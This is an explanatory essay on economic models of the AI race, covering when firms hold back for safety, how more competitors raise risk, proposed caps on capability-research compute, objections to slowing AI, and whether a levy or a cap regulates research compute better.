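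Suppose safety advances at half the full speed of AI development. In this invented example, developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year, and a rival at full speed lowers it by 10 percent. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, it grows by 5 percent. Whether the extra 5 percentage points are worth the risk depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead of safety. The table assumes that this danger stays the same however far ahead the firms get.

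| Yearly danger while ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing at all times |

The upper limit is 10 percent because a leading firm loses 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth if it slows to half speed while its rival races. If the danger is above 10 percent, the firm prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival won't.

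Between the two limits, firms can keep restraining themselves if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach, and both would be better off doing so. But if each expects the other to race regardless, neither gains by slowing down alone, so both race. An agreement without penalties could therefore work in this range by changing what the firms expect. The agreement has to come early, because firms already far ahead of safety would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

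Safety work can help or hinder this restraint. If safety knowledge advances at three quarters of full speed, the limits fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, so firms can hold back at lower levels of danger. But if safety work only makes it less dangerous to run ahead, it could lower the danger from 7 to 4 percent, and the firms would race.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that develops in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, and keep it. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year and the danger is 5.1 percent, restraint lasts only if firms can hide their progress for at most about three and a half months. At a danger of 6 percent, it lasts even if they can hide it for up to three years. Both figures are new calculations from the paper's formulas. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies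 could shorten the period of secrecy. This would help most when the danger is only just high enough for restraint to be possible.

The model treats the speed of safety research as given, although a required safety share is an attempt to change exactly that.

### More competitors, more speed

That model has two firms, and each can watch the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study an AGI race that can have many firms, each of which decides once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. According to Gan's summary, they find that firms shift towards speed when more of them share a fixed pool of industry resources.

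The contest in Jensen and colleagues' model suggests why this might happen. Suppose equal firms care only about the prize. Then 1 percent more capability is worth half as much to a firm as a 1 percent higher chance of avoiding disaster when there are two firms, and four fifths as much when there are five. With more rivals, each firm has a smaller share of the prize to protect and more to take from the others.

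In Gan's model, each new laboratory brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool, but extra competitors still increase the risk. With two laboratories, each uses 11 percent of its compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, those figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four, they are 95 and 81 percent. Gan assumes here that adding laboratories does not make the industry as a whole more dangerous at a given research share. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

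### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research at 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027. Companies would move compute above the cap to uses such as serving customers and safety research, and audited disclosures would show whether they complied. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

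They call the estimate rough, but simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Suppose a company's total compute doubles every six months, and the cap cuts its research share from 64 percent, as in their example, to 15 percent. It then takes 12.6 months for the company's research compute to return to its original amount. The delay is shorter if progress depends less than proportionally on compute. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the same cut delays the finish by about 9 months if research speed grows with the square root of compute, and by between 11 and 12 if it grows in proportion. (These are new calculations.)

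Dean and Larsen think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. The table shows what several rules would achieve in Gan's model. The 16 months in the second row and the three rows with a 15 or 5 percent research share are new calculations from Gan's formulas.

| Rule for all three laboratories | Research share | Safety share | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
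|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety share of 25% | 75% | 25% | 16 months | 54% |
| Research capped at 15% | 15% | 5% | 25 months | 58% |
| Both of these | 15% | 25% | 25 months | 25% |
| Research capped at 5%, safety share of 25% | 5% | 25% | 33 months | 12% |
| Research share that is best for the laboratories jointly | 0.06% | 5% | 69 months | 6% |

A 15 percent cap or a 25 percent safety share alone leaves the chance of catastrophe above one half, but together they lower it to a quarter. The cap stops laboratories from speeding up as the danger falls and gives the larger safety effort more months to produce results. The row with a 5 percent cap represents the full version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which 70 percent of compute goes to customers. This version achieves most of what the near-ban does in less than half the time.

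A cap on the share of compute a company may use for capability research allows more of that research as the company's total compute grows. If total compute doubles every six months, the company can use four times as much for capability research after a year without breaking the rule. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the required shares as measured capability rises, or limiting the capability of the models that companies may use to automate their own research.

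### The case against speed limits

The clearest drawback of slowing AI development is that people wait longer for AI's benefits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among them. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore prefer measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

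A limit on new systems doesn't take away the existing ones. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine if nobody built stronger ones. A cap on capability research would also free compute for customers to use them.

A rough calculation shows how much extra safety would justify a delay. If people discount future benefits at 5 percent a year, a year's delay costs about 5 percent of everything advanced AI would bring. Counting only those benefits, the delay is worth it if it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than 5 percent, for example from 80 to more than 84 percent. A smaller improvement is enough if a catastrophe would also destroy what people already have. But this calculation treats all the benefits as postponed, and someone who dies before a cure arrives never receives them.

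Another objection is that rivals not bound by the rule would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow the American lead. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, for instance, and use methods that American companies have already tested, so they have less to copy if American progress slows. American companies also have roughly 16 times as much compute, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that ChinaTalk cites.

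ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would cost the United States a good part of its lead but probably not all. A one-year delay would shrink a 13-month lead to about one month if Chinese companies kept up the pace they could manage without American help. Any continued copying could eliminate that remaining month. A shorter delay, or an agreement that included China, would be less risky.

Slowing down also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses while its capabilities are ahead of safety remains at risk until safety catches up. The danger can also grow during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises a plan for the United States and China to pause software progress while building huge amounts of compute, because that compute would make progress much faster if the deal broke down. Dean and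 Larsen's milder cap has the same weakness. A company that raised capability research from 15 percent of its compute back to 64 percent overnight would more than quadruple the compute for that research.

These objections are strongest against a slowdown in which nobody uses the time well. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports major efforts to restrain capabilities but argues against safety researchers largely giving up technical work to campaign for restraint.

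### A price or a cap?

A regulator that wants less capability research can put a levy on research compute or cap it. The two methods could produce the same result if the regulator knew exactly what the compute was worth to developers. In practice it doesn't know, so it can't predict how much compute developers will use under a levy or how much value they will give up under a cap.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the choice between a price and a cap in 1974. His basic result is that a cap works better when the harm from one more unit rises faster than its value to the user falls, and a price works better when the harm rises more slowly.

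In an invented example, a regulator expects developers to use 5 million chip-hours for research if it charges a levy of $5 an hour. At 5 million hours, one more hour does $5 of harm. The value of an extra hour to developers falls by $1 with every million hours used. Every hour then turns out to be worth $2 more to developers than the regulator thought. They use 7 million hours under the levy, but would have stayed at 5 million under a cap set at that level.

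| Harm from one more hour rises, per million hours, by | Best amount | Loss under the levy | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5.5 million hours | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $0.33 | 6.5 million hours | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |

The levy in the first row lets developers use far too much compute, while the cap in the second row forbids research that would have been worth its risk.

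Gan's results favour a cap over a levy. In Gan's model, extra research raises the risk faster at low research shares than at high ones. Increasing the common share from 5 to 10 percent raises the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 52 percent, while increasing it from 50 to 75 percent adds only about 4 points. Mistakes are therefore dangerous at the low shares a cautious regulator would aim for. A regulator using a levy would be likely to make large mistakes, because halving or doubling the strength of the contest can move the share laboratories choose to as low as 8 percent or as high as 95 percent, and no regulator is likely to know that strength within a factor of two.

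Developers' willingness to pay is also a poor guide to what research is worth. A levy normally allows the most valuable uses to continue, because those users will pay it. But in a race, a laboratory may pay mainly to take the prize from a rival, and changing who wins is worth nothing to society as a whole.

Jensen and colleagues' equations give less reason to prefer a cap. In the earlier example with a theta of 0.5, doubling the price of capability compute cuts its use by about half but lowers the chance of disaster by less than 2 percentage points. If that is right, a moderate error in the amount of research barely changes the risk, and a levy has the advantage over a cap of still allowing research that turns out to be unusually valuable.

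A government could also combine a tax with a cap. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends several layers of restrictions on research compute and a deployment tax based on a system's capability. In such a scheme, the cap would limit the effects of setting the tax at the wrong level.

The penalty for breaking a cap matters as much as the level of the cap. If a company pays a fine of $20 for every chip-hour above the limit, the cap works as a $20 levy on those hours, and a company that expects to gain more than $20 from each hour will pay it. Companies in a close race will comply with a cap only if the penalty is something they can't treat as an expense, such as losing access to new chips.
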